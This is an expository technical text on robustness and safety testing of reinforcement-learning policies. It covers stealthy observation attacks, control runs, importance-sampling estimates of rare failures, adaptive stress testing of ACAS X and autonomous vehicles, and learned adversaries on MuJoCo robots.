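A victim that notices an attack can shut down or call for help, so a real attacker has a reason to stay hidden. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this into a budget:

KL( ρ ‖ ρ′ ) ≤ η

Here ρ gives the probability of each possible sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ′ gives that probability under attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If it is zero, no detector can do better than guessing, however large the individual changes are.

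In the simplest example, the victim sees which of two starting states it is in and picks one action. The states occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the reward depends on both state and action. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the average return from 1 to 0. But the victim then sees the rarer state in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, which it would eventually detect. An undetectable attacker shows the wrong state every time the rarer state occurs and half the time the more common one does. The victim then sees the rarer state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack, and its average return is 1/6.

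Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained attackers on four simulated control tasks. They gave the victim an anomaly detector tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes without an attack. The table compares their attack with a conventional learned attack at the larger of the two perturbation sizes they used for both attacks.

| Task | Return, no attack | Return, conventional attack (episodes flagged) | Return, illusory attack (episodes flagged) |
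|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) |
| Pendulum | −189.4 | −1,387.0 (100%) | −980.0 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 | −1,643.8 (100%) | −240.6 (0%) |
| Hopper | 958.1 | −761.5 (95.6%) | −260.9 (1.6%) |

In CartPole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, the attacker could stay hidden and still do almost as much damage as with the conventional attack. In the other three tasks, the illusory attack did 66% to 71% as much damage as the conventional one. Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted the attack to the sensitivity of this particular detector, so a better detector might catch it. They also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students, who called 34% of the unattacked runs suspicious, 32% of those under illusory attack and 81% of those under the conventional attack. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate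 difference between the unattacked runs and those under illusory attack.

Limiting how detectable an attack can be makes sense only if something monitors the robot and can act on an alarm. A tester worried about faulty sensors has no reason to impose this limit, because faults occur whether or not they are easy to spot.

### Controls

Suppose the robot falls in 30% of attacked episodes. The tester also has to run the same policy from the same starting conditions without the attack. If the robot falls in 28% of those episodes, the policy was already poor and the attack made little difference.

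Comparing the attack with random perturbations of equal size shows whether the attacker's choices matter. If the random perturbations cause as many falls, the policy can't cope with ordinary noise of that size, and there was no need to search for a special weakness. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.04 normally shifts every reading by the full 0.04, but noise drawn uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04 shifts each by only 0.02 on average, so a fairer control shifts every reading by the full amount, up or down at random. If the attack is temporally coupled, the random errors should also drift slowly, because errors that keep changing sign partly cancel out. Gleave used the same kind of control when he attacked policies through an opponent. He told Filan that an opponent moving at random looked much like the trained one but didn't have the same effect on the victim.

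The same algorithm produces policies that vary in robustness depending on the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Anyone who claims that a training method produces robust policies therefore needs to train with several seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Liang and colleagues trained each type of agent with ten seeds and reported the one with the median performance under attack. Someone deciding whether to deploy one finished policy only needs to test that policy, but should still train the attacker with several seeds, since a policy can look robust merely because the attacker's training went badly.

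### Attackers who can rewrite sensor readings

Gleave complained to Filan that attackers can't normally add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensors, and that anyone with that much control has much easier ways to break the robot. For example, someone who can alter the lean reading a thousand times an episode could probably switch off the motors. He found research on these attacks interesting for what it reveals about neural networks, but he wanted threat models closer to what attackers can do or what might happen naturally.

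This is mostly right as a point about security, but some attackers can change what a sensor picks up without touching the robot. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite research on misleading cameras by altering the objects in front of them.

The complaint is weaker when the concern is accidents. Liu and colleagues justify their observation attacks by citing unavoidable sensor errors and mistakes in the software that interprets sensor data. A robot's lean reading can be wrong by 0.04 without anyone tampering with it. If the policy stays up under every error of that size, it will also stay up under the ones that occur naturally. A fall is weaker evidence if the error that caused it would never occur by chance, so the tester should take ε from measurements of the real sensors and limit how fast the errors change.

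### What the RoAd-RL library standardises

Results are hard to compare when researchers choose their own attacks, budgets and measures. RoAd-RL, the library Mohan and colleagues used for their LunarLander and highway-driving results, splits a test into four interchangeable parts: a policy, an attack, a defence and a metric. The attack alters each observation, the defence tries to clean it up, and the policy acts on the result. The metrics include average return, the average over the worst episodes, and the rate of safety violations. Mohan and colleagues ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, each with the same five values of ε and 600 episodes.

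Several defences did more harm than the attacks. On LunarLander, a detector that replaced suspicious observations with the last accepted one lowered the DQN agent's score under FGSM from 0.793 of normal to −2.018. Averaging the last three observations worked better, raising the soft actor-critic agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But this smoothing cut the soft actor-critic agent's score on the highway from about 1.00 to about 0.54, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. Testing a defence therefore also requires a control run with the defence on and no attack.

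Even with a shared library, the comparison has gaps. RoAd-RL measures ε with the ℓ∞ norm for agents that choose from a list of actions and with the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous controls. On LunarLander's eight readings, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05 × √8, or about 0.14, so the two kinds of agent did not face equal budgets. The three seeds varied the test episodes, not the training, and the published comparison has no random-noise attack. One highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. It may be very robust, or it may choose the same action whatever it observes. Feeding it random observations would help show which.

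### A specification for the upright robot

The tester examines version 3 of the balancing policy on a dry floor without wind. Each episode starts with a forward lean drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05 and lasts at most 1,000 steps. The policy fails if the torso drops below 0.6 metres at any step, and the tester also records the return. The attacker knows the policy's weights and can change the four sensor readings, but not the motors or the floor. It may shift each reading by up to 0.04, the largest error that engineers have measured on the real sensors, and may change each shift by at most 0.008 from one step to the next. It may act on every step and need not avoid detection, because the test concerns faulty sensors. The tester trains five attackers with different seeds, keeps the one that causes the most falls, and runs it for 1,000 new episodes. The tester then runs the policy from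 the same 1,000 starting positions without an attack, and again with random errors that drift within both limits. The three resulting fall rates apply only to version 3. To evaluate the training method, the tester would have to repeat the whole procedure on policies trained with other seeds.

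## Estimating how often a policy fails when failures are rare

The specification for the balancing robot ends with 1,000 runs without an attack. That is enough to estimate the fall rate if the robot falls in one episode out of twenty. If it falls once in 100,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that the tester sees no falls, just as they would if the robot never fell. An attack can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The failure rate is the probability that an episode drawn from ordinary conditions ends in the defined failure. To estimate it when failures are rare, the tester needs either very many episodes or a good way of choosing them.

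### How much a run of successes shows

Call the failure rate r, and suppose that episodes fail independently of each other. The chance that n episodes all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. After n successes, the tester can reject with 95% confidence any r that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is the r for which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

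r ≈ 3 / n

A thousand runs without a fall therefore show only that the robot falls less than about once in 333 episodes. By the same equation, it takes 3 / r random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how large this number can be for an ordinary research policy. They trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and counted a failure whenever the head dropped below 0.7 metres. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. The median policy of the five they tested failed once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

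One failure is also too few for a good estimate. With k failures, the typical relative error is about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, which would require 11 million episodes for the humanoid. Fewer runs are practical on physical machines. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Collecting 100 failures by random sampling would take about 280,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to show that the car is worth deploying.

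### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of episodes needed by choosing where episodes start. Let f*(x) be the probability that the policy fails from starting condition x. Chance also affects what happens after the start, so f*(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A tester who knew f* could repeatedly run the policy from the starting condition where failure is most likely until it failed. In practice the tester has to learn an approximation, f, and the finished policy provides almost no failures to learn from. Even 300,000 episodes of the humanoid would contain only about three.

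Earlier versions of the same policy fail much more often, and their failures are already in the training records. For each episode, the records contain the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise added to the actions, and whether the policy failed. Uesato and colleagues left out the beginning of training, when the policy failed constantly, and trained a second network on the remaining 200,000 or so episodes to predict failure from the first three items. To apply it to the finished policy, they set the stage of training to the end and the noise to zero.

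This network's estimates of how often the finished policy fails overall may be badly wrong, but that matters little for the search, which uses only the ranking of the starts. If every predicted probability is ten times too high, the same start still ranks first.

The search has three steps, which the tester repeats until the policy fails:

1. Draw 10,000 starting conditions at random from the ordinary distribution.
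2. Compute f for all of them, which is cheap because it doesn't involve running the policy.
3. Run the policy from the start with the highest f.

Drawing a new batch each time protects the search against errors in f. If the tester always used the single start with the highest predicted risk, and the network was wrong about that start, the search would never end.

The median humanoid policy failed after 33 episodes of this search, compared with 110,000 episodes of random testing. Uesato and colleagues also tested policies that drive a car around randomly generated race tracks, where hitting a wall counts as a failure. They drew tracks in batches of 1,000, and the median driving policy failed after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Across the five policies in each task, the search needed a median of 3,100 times fewer episodes for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for driving. The humanoid search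 took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. This found a failure in the median humanoid policy after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five policies passed all of these cases and still failed from other starts, so anyone relying on this method would have approved it. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts failures by simulating episodes inside a learned model of the environment, notes that the finished policy may have learned to handle starts that once caused failures, and that a search beginning from known failures may only find them again. It therefore reruns each case on the finished policy and counts only new failures.

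Testers without training records can use what they know about the task. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) begin with the conditions a person would expect to be hardest, such as a high initial speed in CartPole, and then place each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones. This reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. They spread the tests out because a policy can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. Some of the policies they examined failed throughout a continuous block of conditions, while others failed only at scattered points. Concentrating the search on hard cases works much better for the first kind of policy.

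### Correcting for the choice of starts

The share of failures in such a search says nothing directly about ordinary use, because the tester has picked the starts that are most likely to fail. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it. The estimate of the failure rate is

r̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ,  with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

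where cᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. If the tester chooses a start 50 times as often as it occurs, each failure from it counts for one fiftieth. The average comes out right because the tester chooses x with probability q(x), the policy then fails with probability f*(x), and the failure counts for p(x)/q(x). The product of the three is p(x) · f*(x), and adding this up over all starts gives r. This holds for any q that gives some chance to every start from which the policy can fail.

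The choice of q does affect how widely the estimate scatters around the right answer. The scatter depends on the sum of p(x)² · f*(x) / q(x) over all starts, and the q that makes this sum smallest is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f*(x)

So if one start is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as another that occurs equally often, the tester should choose it 10 times as often. Choosing it 100 times as often would make failures from the safer start so rare, and give them such large weights, that one more or one fewer would change the estimate a lot.

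In practice, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor f in place of f*. They drew a start from the ordinary distribution, kept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise drew again. They ran the policy from each start they kept and added 1/√f(x) to a total whenever it failed. They then divided the total by the number of runs and multiplied the result by the average of √f over a large random sample of starts, which again doesn't require running the policy. If f is ten times too high everywhere, the error cancels out of the estimate.

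### A worked example with hard and ordinary starts

Suppose the balancing robot begins 0.1% of episodes from hard starts, already leaning and moving fast. It falls in 1% of these episodes and never in the others. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. With random testing, the tester needs 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Testing only hard starts reduces this to 300 episodes.

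If the tester runs 10,000 episodes from hard starts, about 100 end in a fall. The tester counts each fall as 0.001 of a fall, because hard starts make up 0.1% of ordinary use and 100% of the test. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need 10 million episodes to be as accurate.

Suppose the robot also falls once in every 100,000 episodes that begin from ordinary starts. Ordinary starts make up 99.9% of all episodes, so they add almost exactly one in 100,000 to the overall failure rate, bringing the true rate to about two in 100,000. A tester who runs only hard starts still estimates one in 100,000 and misses half the risk. The tester can't see the mistake in the data, because there are still about 100 falls and the estimate still looks accurate to within 10%.

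Adding a few ordinary starts hardly helps. If they make up 1% of the 10,000 runs, the tester tries 100 of them and has a 0.1% chance of seeing a fall among them. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the estimate stays near one in 100,000. In the remaining test, a single fall with a weight of about 100 raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 500 times too high. The method is unbiased because the average over all these tests is correct, but almost everyone who uses it will report about half the true rate.

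*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for language models. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a freak result distorts the estimate less. But only 1,000 of 10,000 runs then have ordinary starts, and there is still a 99% chance that none of those 1,000 fail.

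Under the square-root rule, hard starts get a share of the runs proportional to 0.001 × √0.01 = 0.0001, and ordinary starts get a share proportional to 0.999 × √0.00001, or about 0.0032. An ideal tester would therefore give about 97% of the runs to ordinary starts and would need about half as many episodes as with random testing. The thousandfold reduction in the first version of the example came entirely from having all the failures in one small, known group.

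### How well the estimates worked

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The table shows these results alongside the search results.

| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median policy) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
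| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the saving is a factor of 34 for estimating the failure rate and 3,100 for finding a failure. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, but an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the overall failure rate.

Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that the predictor had not overlooked any important kind of failure, because if it had, large weights would have made the estimates vary widely. This is convincing for their two tasks, because they had measured the true rates separately with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who needs the method can't run that many episodes, and so has only the weighted failures to go by.

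The method also helps in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using guided testing failed less than a third as often as the one chosen using random testing. The last version was not the safest, because the failure rate rose and fell during training.

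### Searching for the likeliest failure

Some failures depend on what happens during the episode more than on how it starts. An aircraft may be in no danger until another one turns towards it. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an attacker that chooses the disturbance x at each step and receives the reward

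- R_E, a constant that is zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in state s

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so it is higher for sequences that are more probable as a whole. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, the attacker learns to cause a failure first and then to make it as likely as possible. Without the third term, the attacker would learn to cause absurd events, such as an oncoming driver swerving into the car at the last moment, which would make almost any car crash.

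Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The attacker controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the software in compiled form, so the attacker couldn't read its internal state. Instead, the attacker chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. They ran the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

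The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% does not measure how often the system fails. In a separate study of nearly 6 million random encounters drawn from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

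The developers gained a list of causes. In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. In another case, three aircraft all received instructions to climb at the same rate, because aircraft coordinate only in pairs. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other cases were less useful, such as a pilot suddenly diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought these were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

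They also ran ACAS X in parallel with the older system, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but its alerts came later, which was sometimes a disadvantage when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

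*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the simulated truck while the attacker added errors to its perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random episodes, so by the 3/n rule the crash rate in this scenario is below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method, which trains a model to generate error sequences like those that bring the vehicles closest together, caused nine crashes in 300 episodes.

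The second method's crashes were more varied and involved more probable errors, although the method looks far worse. The stress test tended to find one pattern and repeat it, so its 284 crashes may amount to only a few weaknesses. Of the nine other crashes, four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and five were failures of the planning software. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on a road, because Warner and colleagues did not measure real sensors' errors. They chose an error distribution meant to be at least as bad as that of any sensor that meets the requirements.

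### Driving tests with adversarial traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined an attacker that acts during the episode with importance sampling, so that they could estimate a crash rate. They first built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers. They then trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, at selected moments and with a learned probability. The rest of the time these vehicles drove as the recorded drivers did. Each crash counts with the weight

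w = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ)

where P is the probability that real traffic would make manoeuvre u in state s, and q is the probability in the test. If real drivers cut in at some moment with probability 0.0001 and the test vehicle does so with probability 0.1, a crash that follows counts for a thousandth.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train this traffic, because almost every time step of driving is uneventful and carries no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the time steps when no crash was possible in the near future and joined the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps.

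On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the 400-metre trips in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, which takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million trips, in natural traffic. In the adversarial traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often. After weighting these crashes, they reached the same precision with an average of 91,000 trips, fewer by a factor of about 2,100. For 25-kilometre trips, the factor was about 940.

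They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed simulated traffic into its software, so that it reacted to vehicles that weren't there. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

Such a test can underestimate the true crash rate. This happened in a variant of the training where Feng and colleagues let the traffic learn only from its own latest behaviour, even though it caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress. They could tell the estimate was too low because they had also run 234 million trips in natural traffic.

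### Whether the simulator has the right crash rate

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulated drivers are too careful, that rate will differ from the real one, however precise the estimate is. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that simulations produce significantly too few crashes when drivers' deviations from their usual behaviour follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution gives very little probability to the extreme actions that cause crashes. With a distribution that makes those actions more likely, the simulated crash rate for human drivers was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, statistically indistinguishable from the real rate.

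Developers can also check the simulator against accident records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulated traffic, against 3.00 in five years of data from Michigan. The close match is partly a result of fitting. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the developers adjust how often simulated drivers make each type of error until the frequencies of different crashes match real statistics. The comparison also concerns human drivers, and an automated car may crash for other reasons. Even if the simulator models traffic accurately, it could misrepresent what the car's cameras see in low sun.

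*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critical review, criticizes some studies for reporting failure rates without any evidence that these reflect what would happen on a road. It also warns against counting the same failure many times. In one set of 52 scenarios, it found that only 4 were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

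### Failures that nobody has seen before

All these methods can miss a new kind of failure. Suppose the balancing robot shuffles its feet early in training and later learns to catch itself with a long step, which usually works but sometimes makes it slip. No earlier version took long steps, so the training record contains no such falls, and the predictor rates the starts that lead to them as safe. Uesato and colleagues accept that their approach isn't sufficient if the finished policy fails in ways very unlike those of weaker versions.

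Training the predictor on weaker versions of the policy gives some protection, because it then usually overestimates the risk and keeps more starts in the test. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that assigns a higher risk to starts unlike any in its training data. This helps with unfamiliar starts, but not with the long step, which can slip from a familiar one. They also recommend running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but the random tests catch a new kind of failure only if it is common enough to appear in them.

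An incomplete simulator limits these tests, just as an incomplete world model limits a proof. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so their estimate can't include crashes on ice. Stress testing has the same limit, because the attacker can choose only disturbances that someone has put into the model.

If the robot completes 3,000 random episodes on the floors where it will work without falling, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it falls there less than once in 1,000 episodes. This bound is a hundred times weaker than a simulated estimate of one in 100,000, but it covers every cause of a fall that was present on those floors, including those nobody thought to simulate.

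## Attacking what the policy observes

The specification for the balancing robot requires the tester to train five attackers. This takes a lot of computation, and there are ways to look for damaging sensor errors that take much less. If one of these makes the robot fall, the tester has found a failure and can stop. If it doesn't, either the policy is robust or the attack is too weak to reveal the problem, and only a stronger attack can help distinguish the two.

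### Perturbing every step

The method that takes the least compute is to apply FGSM or PGD to every observation, as Huang and colleagues did on Atari games. FGSM needs only one gradient per step. On Atari, the attacker pushes the policy away from the action it would otherwise take. A robot with continuous motor commands has no list of actions, so the attacker needs another target. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced two. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that moves the policy's action distribution furthest from the original. The Robust Sarsa attack first trains a new estimate of the victim's action-value function Q, then searches for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. An older method, the critic attack, does the same with the value estimates learned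 during the victim's own training.

All of these attacks compute each perturbation separately. MAD can't distinguish a large, harmless change in action from a small one that tips the robot over. The two attacks that use Q account for later rewards, but they assume no further interference with the victim after the current step.

### Perturbing a few well-chosen steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that most perturbations in an every-step attack are wasted. In Pong, it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is at the other end of the screen. They wrote the attacker's problem as

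minimise the return, with õₜ = oₜ + bₜδₜ, bₜ = 0 or 1, and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

where bₜ is 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and Γ is the number of steps it may perturb. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose the b's, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues therefore used a simple rule and attacked whenever

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s) ≥ β

The quantity c(s) is the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions. It is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when any move will do. Lin and colleagues calculated the probabilities for DQN agents from the Q values. At each chosen step, they looked for a perturbation of at most 0.007 per pixel that would make the victim take its least preferred action.

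The experiments used DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command). On average, the timed attack did as much damage as attacking every step, while perturbing only 25% of the steps. A3C agents were less vulnerable than DQN agents in most of the games, though not in Pong.

Lin and colleagues also made an early attack that plans ahead, the "enchanting" attack, which tries to steer the victim into a state the attacker has picked. A video model predicts the frames that would follow a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. It then perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence, and replans at the next step. For targets up to 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five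 games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted badly.

### The best attack as a reinforcement learning problem

To say what the strongest possible attack is, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* defines a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one part to the usual five:

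M = (S, A, B, P, R, γ)

B(s) is the set of states the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s. For the robot, it contains every set of readings within 0.04 of the true ones. The attacker picks a state s̃ from B(s), and the victim samples its action from π(a | s̃). The next state then depends on that action and the true state s, not on s̃. The definition assumes the state contains everything the victim observes.

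Suppose the victim is fixed, as it is in a test. Let V(s) be the average return it collects from state s under the best attack. Then

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

This is the attacker's *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For each observation it could show, the attacker works out which actions the victim would take, what reward they would bring now, and how much the victim could still collect afterwards if the attack continued. It then shows the observation with the lowest total. If there are few enough states, a tester can solve the equation by setting V to zero everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

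Now write W(s) = −V(s) for the attacker's own value. The equation becomes

W(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ −R(s, a) + γW(s′) ]

This is the ordinary equation for the best policy in a Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the observations it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The victim's policy is fixed, so it responds to each observation with fixed probabilities, and the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker.

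This works only if the attacker's state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the victim policy keeps a memory of earlier observations, the attacker's state must include that memory. If the perturbation can change by at most 0.008 per step, as in the robot's specification, the state must include the previous perturbation. If the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, the state must include the remaining budget.

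A policy that is optimal without an attacker can be the worst possible with one. In a three-state example from the same paper, the optimal policy takes a particular action in each state, and an attacker that always shows it the wrong state reduces its return to zero. A policy that picks actions at random has a lower return in ordinary use, but the attacker can't lower its return further because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

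### A corridor with a ledge

Suppose a victim walks along a corridor of ten cells, one cell per step. In nine of the cells, a wrong action makes it bump into the wall and lose 1 point but doesn't slow it down. Cell 8 runs along a ledge, where a wrong action deducts 100 points and ends the episode. The victim makes no mistakes when its observations are correct. The attacker can trigger a wrong action in any cell, but may perturb only one step per episode.

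A step-by-step attack maximizes only the immediate damage at each step. In cell 1, the victim loses 1 point if the attacker perturbs and 0 if the attacker does nothing, so the attacker perturbs. The victim bumps into the wall, then walks safely past the ledge and finishes with a total loss of 1 point.

A planned attack works backwards from the end. Let cₜ be the cost of a wrong action in cell t, and let Lₜ be the most that the attacker can still cost the victim from cell t onwards if it hasn't used its perturbation. It can use it now and gain cₜ, or wait and gain whatever is available later:

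Lₜ = max( cₜ, Lₜ₊₁ )

Cell 10 is the last cell, so L₁₀ = 1. In cell 9, L₉ = max(1, 1) = 1. In cell 8, L₈ = max(100, 1) = 100. In cell 7 the attacker can take 1 point now or 100 by waiting, so L₇ = 100, and the same is true of every earlier cell. The attacker therefore waits for the ledge and takes 100 points from the victim with the same budget.

An attacker using Lin and colleagues' timing rule might also wait for the ledge. For a DQN victim with correct Q values and two actions, the actions' values differ by 1 in an ordinary cell, which gives c = 0.46, and by 100 at the ledge, which gives c ≈ 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker waits until cell 8. But if the victim's policy gives the right action a probability of 0.99 in every cell, c is 0.98 everywhere and the attacker strikes in cell 1. The rule measures how strongly the victim prefers an action, which may not reflect how much harm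 a mistake would do.

Even with correct Q values, the rule misses failures that take more than one perturbation to cause. Suppose the ledge is in a side passage off cell 4, which the victim never enters on its own, and the attacker has two perturbations. The victim loses 1 point for each step in the passage, so a wrong turn loses it 2 points, one on the way in and one on the way out. That gives c = 0.76. The timed attack never starts if its threshold is 0.9, and if the threshold is 0.4, it uses both perturbations on bumps in cells 1 and 2. The Bellman attacker turns the victim into the passage and then sends it over the edge, for a total loss of 101 points.

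### Training the attacker

Real tasks have too many states to solve the equation exactly, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network as the attacker. At each step:

1. The attacker network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The program adds the perturbation to the state and moves any number that is more than ε from its true value back to the limit.
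3. The victim acts on the result, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The program records −r as the attacker's reward.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the attacker's weights after each batch of steps. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which had also trained the victims. Training the attacker requires running the victim many times, but doesn't require access to the victim's weights or gradients.

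They compared this attacker with five others on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for victims trained without protection. "Snooping" is an attack that doesn't use the victim's weights.

| Robot (ε) | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Snooping | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 2,234 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
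| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,786 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 3,668 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,637 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in every row. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while the learned attacker made it run backwards, which is why its returns there are negative. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for both attacks and reported the most damaging, so the extra tuning may account for part of these two attacks' lead over the other four, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two.

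They also showed that the weakness doesn't always come from the neural network. They solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network, so the agent had the best move for every cell. An attacker that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell still sent it into a trap repeatedly, because the agent chose the best move for the cell it observed rather than the one it was in.

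### PA-AD: choosing a direction in the space of actions

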